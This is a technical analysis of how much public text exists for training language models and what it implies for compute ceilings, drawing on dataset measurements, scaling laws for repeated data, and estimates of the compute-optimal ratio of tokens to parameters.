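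### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets show that more text is available than developers were using in 2024, especially outside English. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), built from 7.2 petabytes of web archives, has 13 trillion tokens in its multilingual part, up from 7.2 trillion in the previous version. The comparable part of FineWeb, another large open dataset, has 4.9 trillion. The increase between HPLT versions slightly overstates the gain in distinct text, because duplicates in English, Russian and Chinese were removed only within each crawl.

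PDFs are another source. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) cites an open pool with about 4.3 trillion tokens from PDFs. The true supply must be larger, because Common Crawl cuts off long files, formerly at 1 MiB. Foppiano compared the shortened PDFs from a 2021 crawl with the complete originals. The limit had affected only 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text. Standard software could recover very little from the damaged files, so 55 to 62% of all the PDF text in that crawl was lost. Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025, but the new limit would still cut off documents holding 30% of the text.

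Some PDF datasets avoid this problem by downloading the original files again. Even if the full supply of PDF text were three times the 4.3 trillion tokens in the pool, it would add about 13% to a usable stock of 100 trillion tokens and raise the ceiling on training compute by about a quarter. PDFs may matter more than this if long reports and papers are better training material than the average web page.

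FineWeb's 15 trillion English tokens, HPLT's 13 trillion and the 4.3 trillion from PDFs total about 32 trillion, with some overlap. That is roughly a third of the 100 trillion unique usable tokens used to calculate the published ceiling. If no other usable text existed, the ceiling would be about 2.8e27 FLOP, close to the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave. However, these datasets come mostly from Common Crawl, which has less than a third as many distinct addresses as Google's index has pages.

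None of this changes the 2024 estimate of S much. The extraction and deduplication results suggest a lower number, while PDFs and other languages suggest a slightly higher one. All of these effects are small compared with the twelvefold range for the number of pages, which only a better count of pages would narrow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) still expected public text and other kinds of data to support growth for at least a few more years, but warned that human-written text might run out by 2030.

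### Growth until 2030

At Epoch AI's growth rate of 7% a year, the stock of public text would be about 50% larger by 2030. That would raise the ceiling by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 2.7e28 to 6.1e28 FLOP. The better-known estimate of 5e28 FLOP already includes growth up to 2028, so multiplying it by 2.25 would count that growth twice.

The 7% growth estimate is a compromise between conflicting evidence. The number of internet users grows by 2 to 4% a year, and so does the amount of text on the average page. Yet the pivot-word method suggests that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade. Villalobos and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Old pages disappear, with studies finding that 2 to 16% of links break each year. Google may hold its index to a fixed size, dropping less useful pages as new ones appear. Or the index may be missing growth outside the West. They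 settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year, which over six years multiplies the ceiling by 1 to 3.1.

Common Crawl's recent archives allow a rough check on how fast public text is growing. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, including 700 million at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The February, May and June crawls added 626, 668 and 479 million new addresses. At the average rate of these four crawls, twelve crawls a year would add 7.4 billion addresses, or about 10% of the 75 billion that Common Crawl had in 2024. Human-written text is probably growing more slowly, because a new address can lead to an old page the crawler had missed, a copy, or text written by a language model.

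Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor that the amount of data used to train AI was growing by 200% a year (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*). At that pace, a stock of text 50% larger would last less than five months longer.

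## What repeated text is worth

The calculations above mostly count each usable token as three to allow for repetition, while Epoch AI's 2030 article counts it as five. That difference alone changes the text ceiling by a factor of 2.8.

Until 2023 there was little evidence on whether repeating training text helped or hurt. Most large language models had been trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. One exception was Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientific text. Its developers made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens, then stopped because the loss on held-out text (text not used for training) rose slightly at the start of the fifth pass.

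### Four passes at almost no cost

In estimates of how much training compute public text can support, the value assigned to repeated text comes mostly from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). For that paper, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. The text came mainly from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

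In its most relevant experiment, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* held compute fixed at each model size and varied how much of the training text was new. It trained models with 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. In some runs all of those tokens were fresh. In others only a half, a quarter or as little as 1/44 of the text was available, and training repeated it to reach the same total.

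With 44 billion unique tokens and four passes, the largest model finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than with 178 billion fresh tokens. The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks, scaling the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100:

| Passes over the text | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
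| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Up to four passes, the differences are within the noise. Small rises in loss like those that had worried Galactica's developers also appeared, but the loss then resumed falling.

In a second experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the unique text at 100 million tokens and increased compute. For one pass over that text, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 times as many passes. A single pass therefore leaves a lot unlearned, but reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times as much compute.

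### The formula for effective tokens

To put a number on this, suppose that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 75%, five passes are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 passes over fresh text, and no number of passes can be worth more than 4. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced this series with a smooth curve:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

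U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so five epochs mean R = 4. The part in the outer brackets is the repetition multiplier m. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A fit to 182 of the training runs gave R* = 15.4.

For five epochs, m is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−4/15.4)), or about 4.5. For 16 epochs, it is about 10.6. At the end of the fifth epoch, repeating a token is worth 77% as much as training on a fresh one, and at the end of the sixteenth it is worth 38% as much. m never exceeds 1 + R*, or 16.4, regardless of the number of epochs.

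### Why Epoch AI stopped at five

Villalobos and colleagues took from this work a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times. They don't explain where the two ends come from, but they are probably two values of R*. The main fit, with R* = 15.4, also discounts parameters: it treats any beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text as partly wasted. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a version without that second discount too. It has to blame repeated tokens for all of the damage, and its R* is only 2.9. (Strictly, the maximum gains would be 3.9 and 16.4, because the first pass counts as well.)

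Villalobos and colleagues kept the 3-fold gain but reduced the 15-fold gain to 5-fold. They reasoned that a 15-fold gain would take so many passes that training would become very inefficient, and that developers typically make between one and four. The formula supports this, since with R* = 15.4 a 15-fold gain takes about 38 passes, a 5-fold gain 5.6, and a 3-fold gain just over three. Their headline stock of 300 trillion tokens implies a multiplier of about 3 if 20% of the 510 trillion raw tokens are usable.

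### Processed and effective tokens

A repeated token takes as much compute as a fresh one, but the right size for the model depends on the number of effective tokens. A developer who keeps r effective tokens per parameter will train a model with

N = m × U / r

parameters. The text ceiling counts only effective tokens, which gives 6 × N × (m × U) FLOP. The actual run takes 6 × N × (epochs × U). With 100 trillion unique tokens, r = 20 and R* = 15.4, the two counts are:

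| Epochs | Effective tokens | Parameters | FLOP, counting effective tokens | FLOP, counting processed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3.0e27 | 3.0e27 |
| 2 | 197 trillion | 9.8 trillion | 1.2e28 | 1.2e28 |
| 4 | 373 trillion | 18.6 trillion | 4.2e28 | 4.5e28 |
| 5 | 452 trillion | 22.6 trillion | 6.1e28 | 6.8e28 |
| 16 | 1,058 trillion | 52.9 trillion | 3.4e29 | 5.1e29 |
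| 40 | 1,517 trillion | 75.8 trillion | 6.9e29 | 1.8e30 |

At five epochs the actual run takes 11% more compute than the ceiling figure, but at 16 it takes 51% more, and at 40 well over twice as much. Anyone planning data centres needs the figures in the last column. Treating every pass as new text, as Epoch AI's 2030 article did for five epochs, would give 7.7e29 FLOP at 16 epochs, more than double the ceiling figure.

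A sixteenth pass takes as much compute as the first, but the model learns well under half as much from it. A developer with enough compute for the bottom rows would probably stop repeating the text sooner and train a larger model instead, so those rows don't amount to a much higher ceiling.

The table also omits the discount for excess parameters, as calculations of the ceiling generally do. In the five-epoch row, the model is 4.5 times the compute-optimal size for one pass over 100 trillion tokens. With the discount that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, its 22.6 trillion parameters would be worth only about 18 trillion. The table therefore uses R* = 15.4 from their fit but leaves out the discount, which would lower the ceiling. A later reanalysis of the same runs suggests that this omission matters little, because the discount was mostly an artifact of their fitting method.

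### When repetition makes a model worse

The formula's count of effective tokens can level off but never decline, whereas real models get worse after too many passes over the same text. This overfitting happens because they start to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text, and larger models are more prone to it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scaling law that includes overfitting.

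They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the web dataset FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. The runs with repetition cover only part of that range: 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million unique tokens. First they fitted the usual loss formula to the single-pass runs. Then they used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The real losses were higher than predicted, and the gap measures the cost of repetition. In the simplest version of their law, that cost is

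penalty = P × R × N/U

with P = 0.023. Repeated tokens still count in full towards reducing the data penalty, so another pass is worthwhile as long as it helps more there than it adds here. A more accurate version has four fitted constants. In that one the penalty grows faster than linearly: doubling the number of repeats roughly triples it, and doubling the size of the model multiplies it by 2.5.

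Among the runs with repetition, the four-constant version of Lovelace and colleagues' law explains 99% of the variation in loss, while the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues explains 58%. After refitting, the figures are 96% and 87% on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, which Lovelace and colleagues had not used to develop their law.

A good fit to existing runs doesn't prove that a law gives good advice. So they also asked each of three laws for the best model size and number of epochs for a given budget, trained those models and compared the perplexities (lower is better):

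| Unique tokens and compute | Hoffmann's law (repeats count as fresh) | Muennighoff's law | Lovelace's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5e18 FLOP | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million, 1e19 FLOP | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million, 2e19 FLOP | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

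Their law produced the best model each time, always with a larger model and fewer passes over the text. The last two rows use the same text, but the compute doubles from one to the next. Under either of the older laws, that doubling would have given the developer a worse model.

This advice reverses that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended putting extra compute into more passes before more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying loss formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these constants to results from Hoffmann's paper, and the constants explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-pass runs. Constants refitted to those runs explain 99%, and with them the discount for excess parameters almost disappears and the advice reverses. One result still counts against the new advice. With 25 billion unique tokens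 and equal compute, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs beat an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7. That comparison used 50 times as much unique text as any in the table.

Raising weight decay to ten times the usual amount cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. It also raises the loss when text is plentiful, so it helps only once a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. With 250 million unique tokens, the usual and tenfold settings did about equally well at 3e18 FLOP, but at 1e19 FLOP the tenfold setting lowered the perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. Thirty times the usual amount cut P by 97%, but it raised the loss from a single pass so much that it was worth using only when text was extremely scarce.

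### How much m depends on R*

Lovelace and colleagues also refitted the older formula, which makes it possible to compare values of R* from different experiments. They got 7.8 on FineWeb and 7.4 on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages. Strong weight decay raised it to about 14. For the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, with the corrected constants, R* came out at 24 without the parameter discount and 39 with it. The table again assumes 100 trillion unique tokens and r = 20, and counts effective tokens:

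| Source of R* | R* | m after 5 epochs | m after 16 epochs | Ceiling after 5 epochs | Ceiling after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff's runs, no parameter discount | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.0e28 | 4.6e28 |
| Lovelace's runs, FineWeb-Edu | 7.4 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 5.0e28 | 1.7e29 |
| Muennighoff's runs, main fit | 15.4 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 6.1e28 | 3.4e29 |
| Muennighoff's runs, corrected constants, no parameter discount | 23.8 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 6.6e28 | 4.4e29 |

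An eightfold range in R* changes the ceiling by a factor of only 2.2 after five epochs, but by nearly tenfold after 16. This is a better argument for the cap at 5 than the one Villalobos and colleagues gave, because the ceiling depends mostly on the number of tokens and passes up to about five epochs, and after that on R*, which nobody has measured precisely.

The low value of 7.4 is also probably too pessimistic for the ceiling. The older formula fits Lovelace's repeated runs poorly, partly because many of them used models that were very large for their text. The winning models in the table above had 1.4 to 4.4 parameters per unique token. The model at the ceiling, with 22.6 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, has only 0.23, and overfitting is much milder at that ratio. Lovelace's grid includes a model with about 130 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens, or 0.17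 parameters per token. For that model, their own four-constant law implies that five epochs are worth 4.8 passes over fresh text and 16 epochs are worth 9.2. The original formula gives 4.5 and 10.6, so at small scale the two laws give roughly the same values for the kind of run that the ceiling describes.

### Overfitting without counting epochs

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) separates the effects differently, using a formula with one term for a model that is too small, one for training that is too short and one for overfitting. The training-length term counts a repeated token the same as a fresh one. The overfitting term depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique text, but not on the number of passes.

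In Lovelace and colleagues' account, by contrast, every extra pass adds to the damage. Much of the difference comes from what each group measured. Lovelace and colleagues used the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss at any point during training. A developer who keeps the best version of the model wastes only compute by training for too long. On Bryant and Liu's account, m has no fixed maximum like 16.4. Extra passes eventually remove all of the undertraining, leaving an overfitting term that only more unique text or a smaller model can reduce.

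They tested their formula on several sets of published runs, including those of Muennighoff and colleagues, by fitting it to the runs that used less compute and predicting the tenth that used the most. It beat the older formulas on the Muennighoff runs. The effective-token formula, refitted in the same way, was typically off by about 8% in predicting the loss. Errors of that size could easily hide the difference between four passes and fresh text, which was only 0.5%.

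### Mixing in other text, and other kinds of model

Some results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers can repeat text far more than five times. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues at Apple trained about 1,000 models to find the best way to use a small amount of Arabic text (*Mix, Don't Tune*, 2026). When they trained only on 200 million Arabic tokens, the best number of passes was 69 for a model with 150 million parameters but only 7 for one with 1.43 billion. Tuning the larger model's weight decay and learning rate raised its best number to 23.

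Mixing in English helped much more than tuning. For the 1.43-billion-parameter model, it lowered the loss on Arabic text by as much as having 3.2 times as many Arabic tokens would have. On a test of science questions in Arabic, the gain was equivalent to having 8 times as many Arabic tokens, or 13 times as many with tuning. The gains probably differed because the English text contained facts that the Arabic text lacked, and learning those facts barely lowers the loss on ordinary Arabic text. If so, loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model gains from repetition. When Jeha and colleagues trained on Arabic alone, a nearly tenfold increase in model size lowered the loss but left scores on the science questions close to random guessing.

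Another Apple study, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that developers can reuse a scarce text 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plentiful text of other kinds. Neither result raises m for the public stock as a whole, because both need a large supply of other text to dilute the scarce part, and at the ceiling the whole stock is scarce. A developer could still repeat the best text many times and the rest only once or twice, which might make better use of the same stock. But this has risks. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse.

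Diffusion language models might get more out of repetition than autoregressive models, which predict the next token. They learn to restore a passage in which some of the tokens are missing or scrambled. Since the gaps can fall in different places each time, every pass over the same text can be a different task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-token formula to compare how much the two kinds of model gain from repeated text, and finds that diffusion models gain more. Lovelace and colleagues also cite work by Ni and colleagues from the same year, which found that tolerance for repetition depends on what the model is trained to do. The published ceilings all assume ordinary next-token prediction. If developers of the largest models switched to diffusion, values of m well above 5 would become plausible.

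### From 44 billion tokens to 100 trillion

All of these experiments are much smaller than the run they are supposed to inform. The four-epoch result for the largest model comes from training on 44 billion unique tokens, and 100 trillion is about 2,300 times as many. The largest set of unique text that Lovelace and colleagues repeated had 800 million tokens, and 100 trillion is 125,000 times as many.

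The main reason to extrapolate anyway is that the experiment had nearly the same proportions as the ceiling run. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes over 44 billion unique tokens, and this worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. The model had 0.20 parameters per unique token, almost the same as the model at the ceiling, and was trained on about 20 processed tokens per parameter, as the ceiling assumes. The result also held at all three of their model sizes, with no sign that repetition did more harm as the models grew.

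Jeha's experiments give some reason to doubt that tolerance for repetition depends only on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Jeha varied both the size of the model and the amount of Arabic text, so runs with similar ratios can be compared at different scales. At about 0.7 parameters per unique token, the best number of passes was 69 for the smallest model, then 20, 15 and 8 as both the model and the text grew about tenfold. If that decline continued, even five passes would be too many long before the text reached 100 trillion tokens. At about 0.3 parameters per token, which is closer to the ceiling, the best number fell from 60 to 25 and then stayed there. At still lower ratios, it rose with scale. These results are noisy, and Jeha did not tune the settings for each model.

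Lovelace's four-constant law, taken literally, gives an even more pessimistic answer. With the proportions held fixed, its penalty for repetition grows roughly as the square root of the amount of text. For 100 trillion unique tokens, 22.6 trillion parameters and five epochs, the penalty is 3.3, which is more than the entire loss of a small model after a single pass. Even two epochs would be ruinous under this law. These results are not credible, because the law is already inaccurate at a scale that researchers have tested. For an 8.7-billion-parameter model and four passes over 44 billion tokens, it predicts a loss about 1.8% higher than with fresh text, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured 0.5%. Their data and training methods were different, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a law that explains 99% of the variation among small runs can be useless at the scale of the ceiling,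 and the more optimistic formula for effective tokens has not been shown to work at that scale either.

For a stock of 100 trillion unique tokens, a multiplier between 3 and 4.5 seems the most defensible, which puts the ceiling between 2.7e28 and 6.1e28 FLOP. This multiplier corresponds to three to five passes, where the different values of R* nearly agree and a run with the right proportions went well. Justifying a multiplier of 10 or more would require evidence from many more passes at those proportions. The closest evidence is from the 14-epoch runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, whose scores were already clearly lower.

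Larger experiments may not settle the matter quickly, because the value of the multiplier m barely affects model quality at this scale. Under the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, training on 500 trillion effective tokens instead of 300 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.005, or 0.3%. To tell a multiplier of 3 from one of 5, a researcher would have to measure differences smaller than that in some of the most expensive training runs ever made.

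## How many tokens per parameter are compute-optimal

Most of the ceilings so far assume 20 tokens per parameter. If the best ratio were 60, those ceilings would be a third as high. Estimates of the ratio differ by more than a factor of three, and the experiments behind them used less than a millionth of the compute at the ceiling.

### Where 20 comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways:

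- Training curves: they trained models with 70 million to more than 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss, and fitted a trend through the winners.
- Fixed budgets: for each of their nine compute budgets, which ran from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, they fitted a parabola to the valley of losses and took its bottom as the best size.
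- Loss formula: they calculated the best split from the constants of their scaling law, which they had fitted to the final losses from both sets of runs.

Estimates from training curves and from fixed compute budgets both gave about 20 tokens per parameter within the range of the experiments, with little change as the budget grew. The loss formula pointed to smaller models trained on more text. For the budget that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, the estimates ranged from a model of 40 billion parameters with 60 tokens per parameter to one of 70 billion with 20. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla at the larger size, citing the dataset and computational efficiency, so the well-known ratio of 20 is the lowest their estimates supported.

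"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports two direct tests, which show that older models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. At 1e21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters and about 21 tokens per parameter beat one with 4.7 billion parameters and about 7 tokens per parameter. The larger model was roughly the size that Kaplan's scaling law recommended. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, which had about one token per parameter. The tests don't establish the optimal ratio, because neither included a model with 40 or 60 tokens per parameter.

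The three methods nearly agree at the scale of the experiments and disagree badly at the scale of the ceiling. Hoffmann and colleagues published projections for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. At 300 trillion tokens, those projections imply:

| Method | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 13.9 trillion | 22 | 2.5e28 |
| Fixed budgets | 10.2 trillion | 29 | 1.8e28 |
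| Loss formula | 2.7 trillion | 112 | 4.8e27 |

Most of the gap came from a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues had explained the low figure by saying that the loss formula gave more weight to the large runs, where the best model size seemed to grow more slowly. If that explained the whole gap, the loss formula would be the best guide to a run as large as the ceiling.

### The corrected loss formula

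Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model size and compute of a run, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, and the published constants fitted those runs poorly.

The first of two causes was that the fitting program stopped too early. It adjusts the constants until further improvements become negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the improvements look negligible too soon. One of the researchers later confirmed this.

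The second cause was that the paper rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a typical run on 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data penalty 13% too large. It also explains most of the earlier discrepancy for the run of 1.2e20 FLOP, where the published formula gave about 40 tokens per parameter. With the unrounded exponents, the formula gives 28.

The refitted formula is

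L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants, the best ratio is 23 tokens per parameter at 1.2e20 FLOP and 18 at Chinchilla's budget, so the loss formula now agrees with the other two methods. At 300 trillion tokens, the ratio falls to 14 and the ceiling on training compute is 3.9e28 FLOP, eight times the original projection.

The refit is also much less certain than the original estimate was reported to be. Hoffmann and colleagues put b, the exponent for how the optimal amount of text grows with compute, between 0.542 and 0.543. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval is about 50 times as wide, and for budgets of 1e26 FLOP or more it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. With 300 trillion tokens, that range alone puts the ceiling on training compute anywhere between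 1.4e28 and 1.4e29 FLOP.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second, more precise extraction of the same data. This extraction supports the wider interval, and in the central estimate, parameters and text grow at about the same rate.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the result depends heavily on a few runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. In an appendix, they report that including these runs changes little and gives an optimum of about 26 tokens per parameter. But the constants they list, with exponents of 0.345 for parameters and 0.452 for tokens, don't produce that number. Those constants imply about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget and about 1 at 300 trillion tokens, which would put the ceiling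 at 5e29 FLOP.

This is unlikely to be a misprint, because *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same exponents (0.351 and 0.459) from 217 of the reconstructed runs. Leaving out the five runs is still reasonable, since they had more than twice as many parameters as tokens, which is far from any sensible way to train a model, and the loss formula fits them badly. But these five runs out of 245 seem to move the ceiling 14-fold, and so few runs shouldn't have that much effect.

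In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the loss formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed set, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. For runs with 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these equally good fits by a factor of between 14 and 146. They held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so their result is about loss rather than the best ratio, but the same constants determine both. A run of 5e28 FLOP would require extrapolating much further, to about 17 million times the highest budget Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

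### How the best ratio drifts with compute

If the best amount of text grows as C^b, the best number of parameters has to grow as C^(1−b), because their product is proportional to compute. The ratio between them then grows as

C^b / C^(1−b) = C^(2b−1)

When b is exactly 0.5, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same forever. Otherwise it drifts, and there is a long way to drift between the experiments and the ceiling. Suppose that the best ratio is 20 at 3e21 FLOP. For 300 trillion tokens, small changes in b then have these effects:

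| b | Tokens per parameter at the ceiling | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 10 | 5.3e28 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 2.7e28 |
| 0.52 | 37 | 1.5e28 |

A change of 0.02, about one standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, moves the ceiling by almost a factor of two.

Several AI developers have measured b for themselves. Vladimir Nesov compared three of these measurements in a forum post, *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*:

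- The Chinese company DeepSeek found a b of about 0.47 in experiments of up to 3e20 FLOP. The best ratio was about 20 at 3e21 FLOP and would fall to 12 at 4e25.
- Meta found about 0.53 for Llama 3, in experiments of up to 1e22 FLOP. The best ratio was about 23 at 3e21 FLOP and would rise to 41 at 3.8e25, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model.
- Imbue, an American start-up, published a plot in which the best ratio rises from about 12 to about 28 over a 100-fold increase in compute, ending at 3e21 FLOP. That implies a b of about 0.59.

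Calculating a ceiling from one of these requires a compute budget where the ratio is known. For Llama 3, 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8e25 FLOP means 16.1 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 18.6 times as large, so it supports 18.6^(1/b) times as much compute. With Meta's more precise b of 0.537, that factor is 232, and the ceiling is 232 × 3.8e25 = 8.8e27 FLOP.

The same calculation for all three gives:

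| Fit | b | Tokens per parameter at the ceiling | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.476 | 9 | 6.0e28 |
| Llama 3 | 0.537 | 61 | 8.8e27 |
| Imbue | 0.59 | 306 | 1.8e27 |

The DeepSeek exponent comes from a list of published values that Czech and colleagues compiled. Using 0.47 instead gives 7.5e28 FLOP, so the result is sensitive to the exponent's third decimal place.

The three companies' compute-optimal ratios at 3e21 FLOP are all between 20 and 28 tokens per parameter, but their compute ceilings differ by a factor of more than 30. All of that difference comes from extrapolating trends to between 600,000 and 200 million times the compute of the largest experiment. Doubling the stock of text would multiply the ceiling by 4.3 with DeepSeek's exponent and by 3.2 with Imbue's.

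### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement is probably real, because the companies trained on different text. DeepSeek measured b on three datasets and, according to the list compiled by Czech and colleagues, got 0.550 on an early version of its own data, 0.476 on the current version and 0.422 on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. If the best ratio were 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP for all three, the ceilings would range from 6e27 to 5e29 FLOP. DeepSeek attributes the differences in b to better text favouring larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a small difference, with a b of 0.50 on web pages and 0.47 on computer code.

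A developer using all the public text would have to accept worse text than any of these experiments used. If DeepSeek is right about quality, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would then be higher than experiments on carefully chosen text suggest, and the compute ceiling would be lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the method. Meta used the fixed-budget approach, which Czech and colleagues found to be unreliable. This approach fits a parabola to loss against model size, but the actual curve rises more steeply on one side when the two exponents in the loss formula differ, so the bottom of the parabola is slightly off. With perfect data generated from Hoffmann's published formula, and models from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, this effect alone made the estimated number of tokens about 5% too low.

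A larger error comes from testing model sizes that are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues extracted Meta's data points from a chart and used them to compare the fixed-budget approach with fitting the loss formula directly. For the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the fixed-budget approach gave an optimal token count about 60% higher. When the team removed the off-centre points and the budgets where the loss curve was too flat to have a clear minimum, the two estimates were nearly equal.

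At a fixed compute budget, dividing the tokens by 1.6 multiplies the parameters by 1.6, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of 1.6 squared, from Meta's 41 to 16. The loss formula that Czech and colleagues fitted to the Llama 3 data also has nearly equal exponents, which puts b at about 0.51 instead of 0.537. With both corrections, the ratio is 18 tokens per parameter, and the ceiling for 300 trillion tokens rises from 8.8e27 to about 3e28 FLOP, close to the rule-of-thumb estimate.

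DeepSeek also used the fixed-budget approach, so its numbers might need a similar correction, but it isn't clear in which direction. Imbue's estimate is the hardest to believe because it rests on a trend over only two orders of magnitude, which Nesov read off a plot. Extending that trend by almost six more orders of magnitude gives a ratio of over 300.

Other estimates of b fall on both sides of 0.5, including 0.542 for a standard model in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series and 0.424 for the standard models in a study of another type of network. These estimates are hard to dismiss, and a b of 0.424 would put the compute ceiling far above 1e29 FLOP.

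Loss also changes very little near the optimal ratio, which makes the optimum hard to find. Czech and colleagues estimated that Meta's error in the ratio, a factor of about 2.6, wasted only 6.5% of the training compute. Under the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, using four times the optimal ratio in a run at the ceiling would raise the loss by less than 0.001. A developer can safely ignore that difference, but the higher ratio would cut the ceiling for a given stock of text to a quarter.

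Repetition may also change the best ratio. Nesov noticed that in the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, the best ratio rose to about 30 processed tokens per parameter at 20 passes and about 40 at 60 passes. Nesov combined this with the upward drift from Llama 3 and guessed a ratio of 150 for 100 trillion tokens repeated 20 times, which gives a run of 1.6e29 FLOP. The experiments of Lovelace and colleagues suggest that repetition lowers the ratio instead, since their best models were larger and made fewer passes. At three to five passes, the effect is probably small compared with the uncertainty in b.

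For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the more credible estimates at 300 trillion tokens are between about 9 and 30 tokens per parameter. That range includes the estimates from two of Hoffmann's methods, the refitted loss formula, the corrected Llama 3 data and DeepSeek's current data. It puts the ceiling on training compute between 1.8e28 and 6e28 FLOP. The rule of thumb has held up fairly well, though there was little evidence for it in 2022.

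### Sparse models

Many of the largest models are now sparse, and their best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from that of dense models. In a dense model, each layer has a large block of parameters that processes every token. A sparse model has many such blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. One DeepSeek model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token, and it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

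*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula C = 6ND, with N as the number of active parameters, against a full count of the operations in sparse models. The formula was close to the full count at every level of sparsity, and the router adds very few operations.

Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, then looked for the best model at budgets between 3e19 and 1e21 FLOP, with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the optimal number of total parameters rose and the optimal number of active parameters fell. Their explanation is that the additional parameters let the model absorb more text, while the smaller active part uses less compute per token, so the model can train on more tokens within the same budget.

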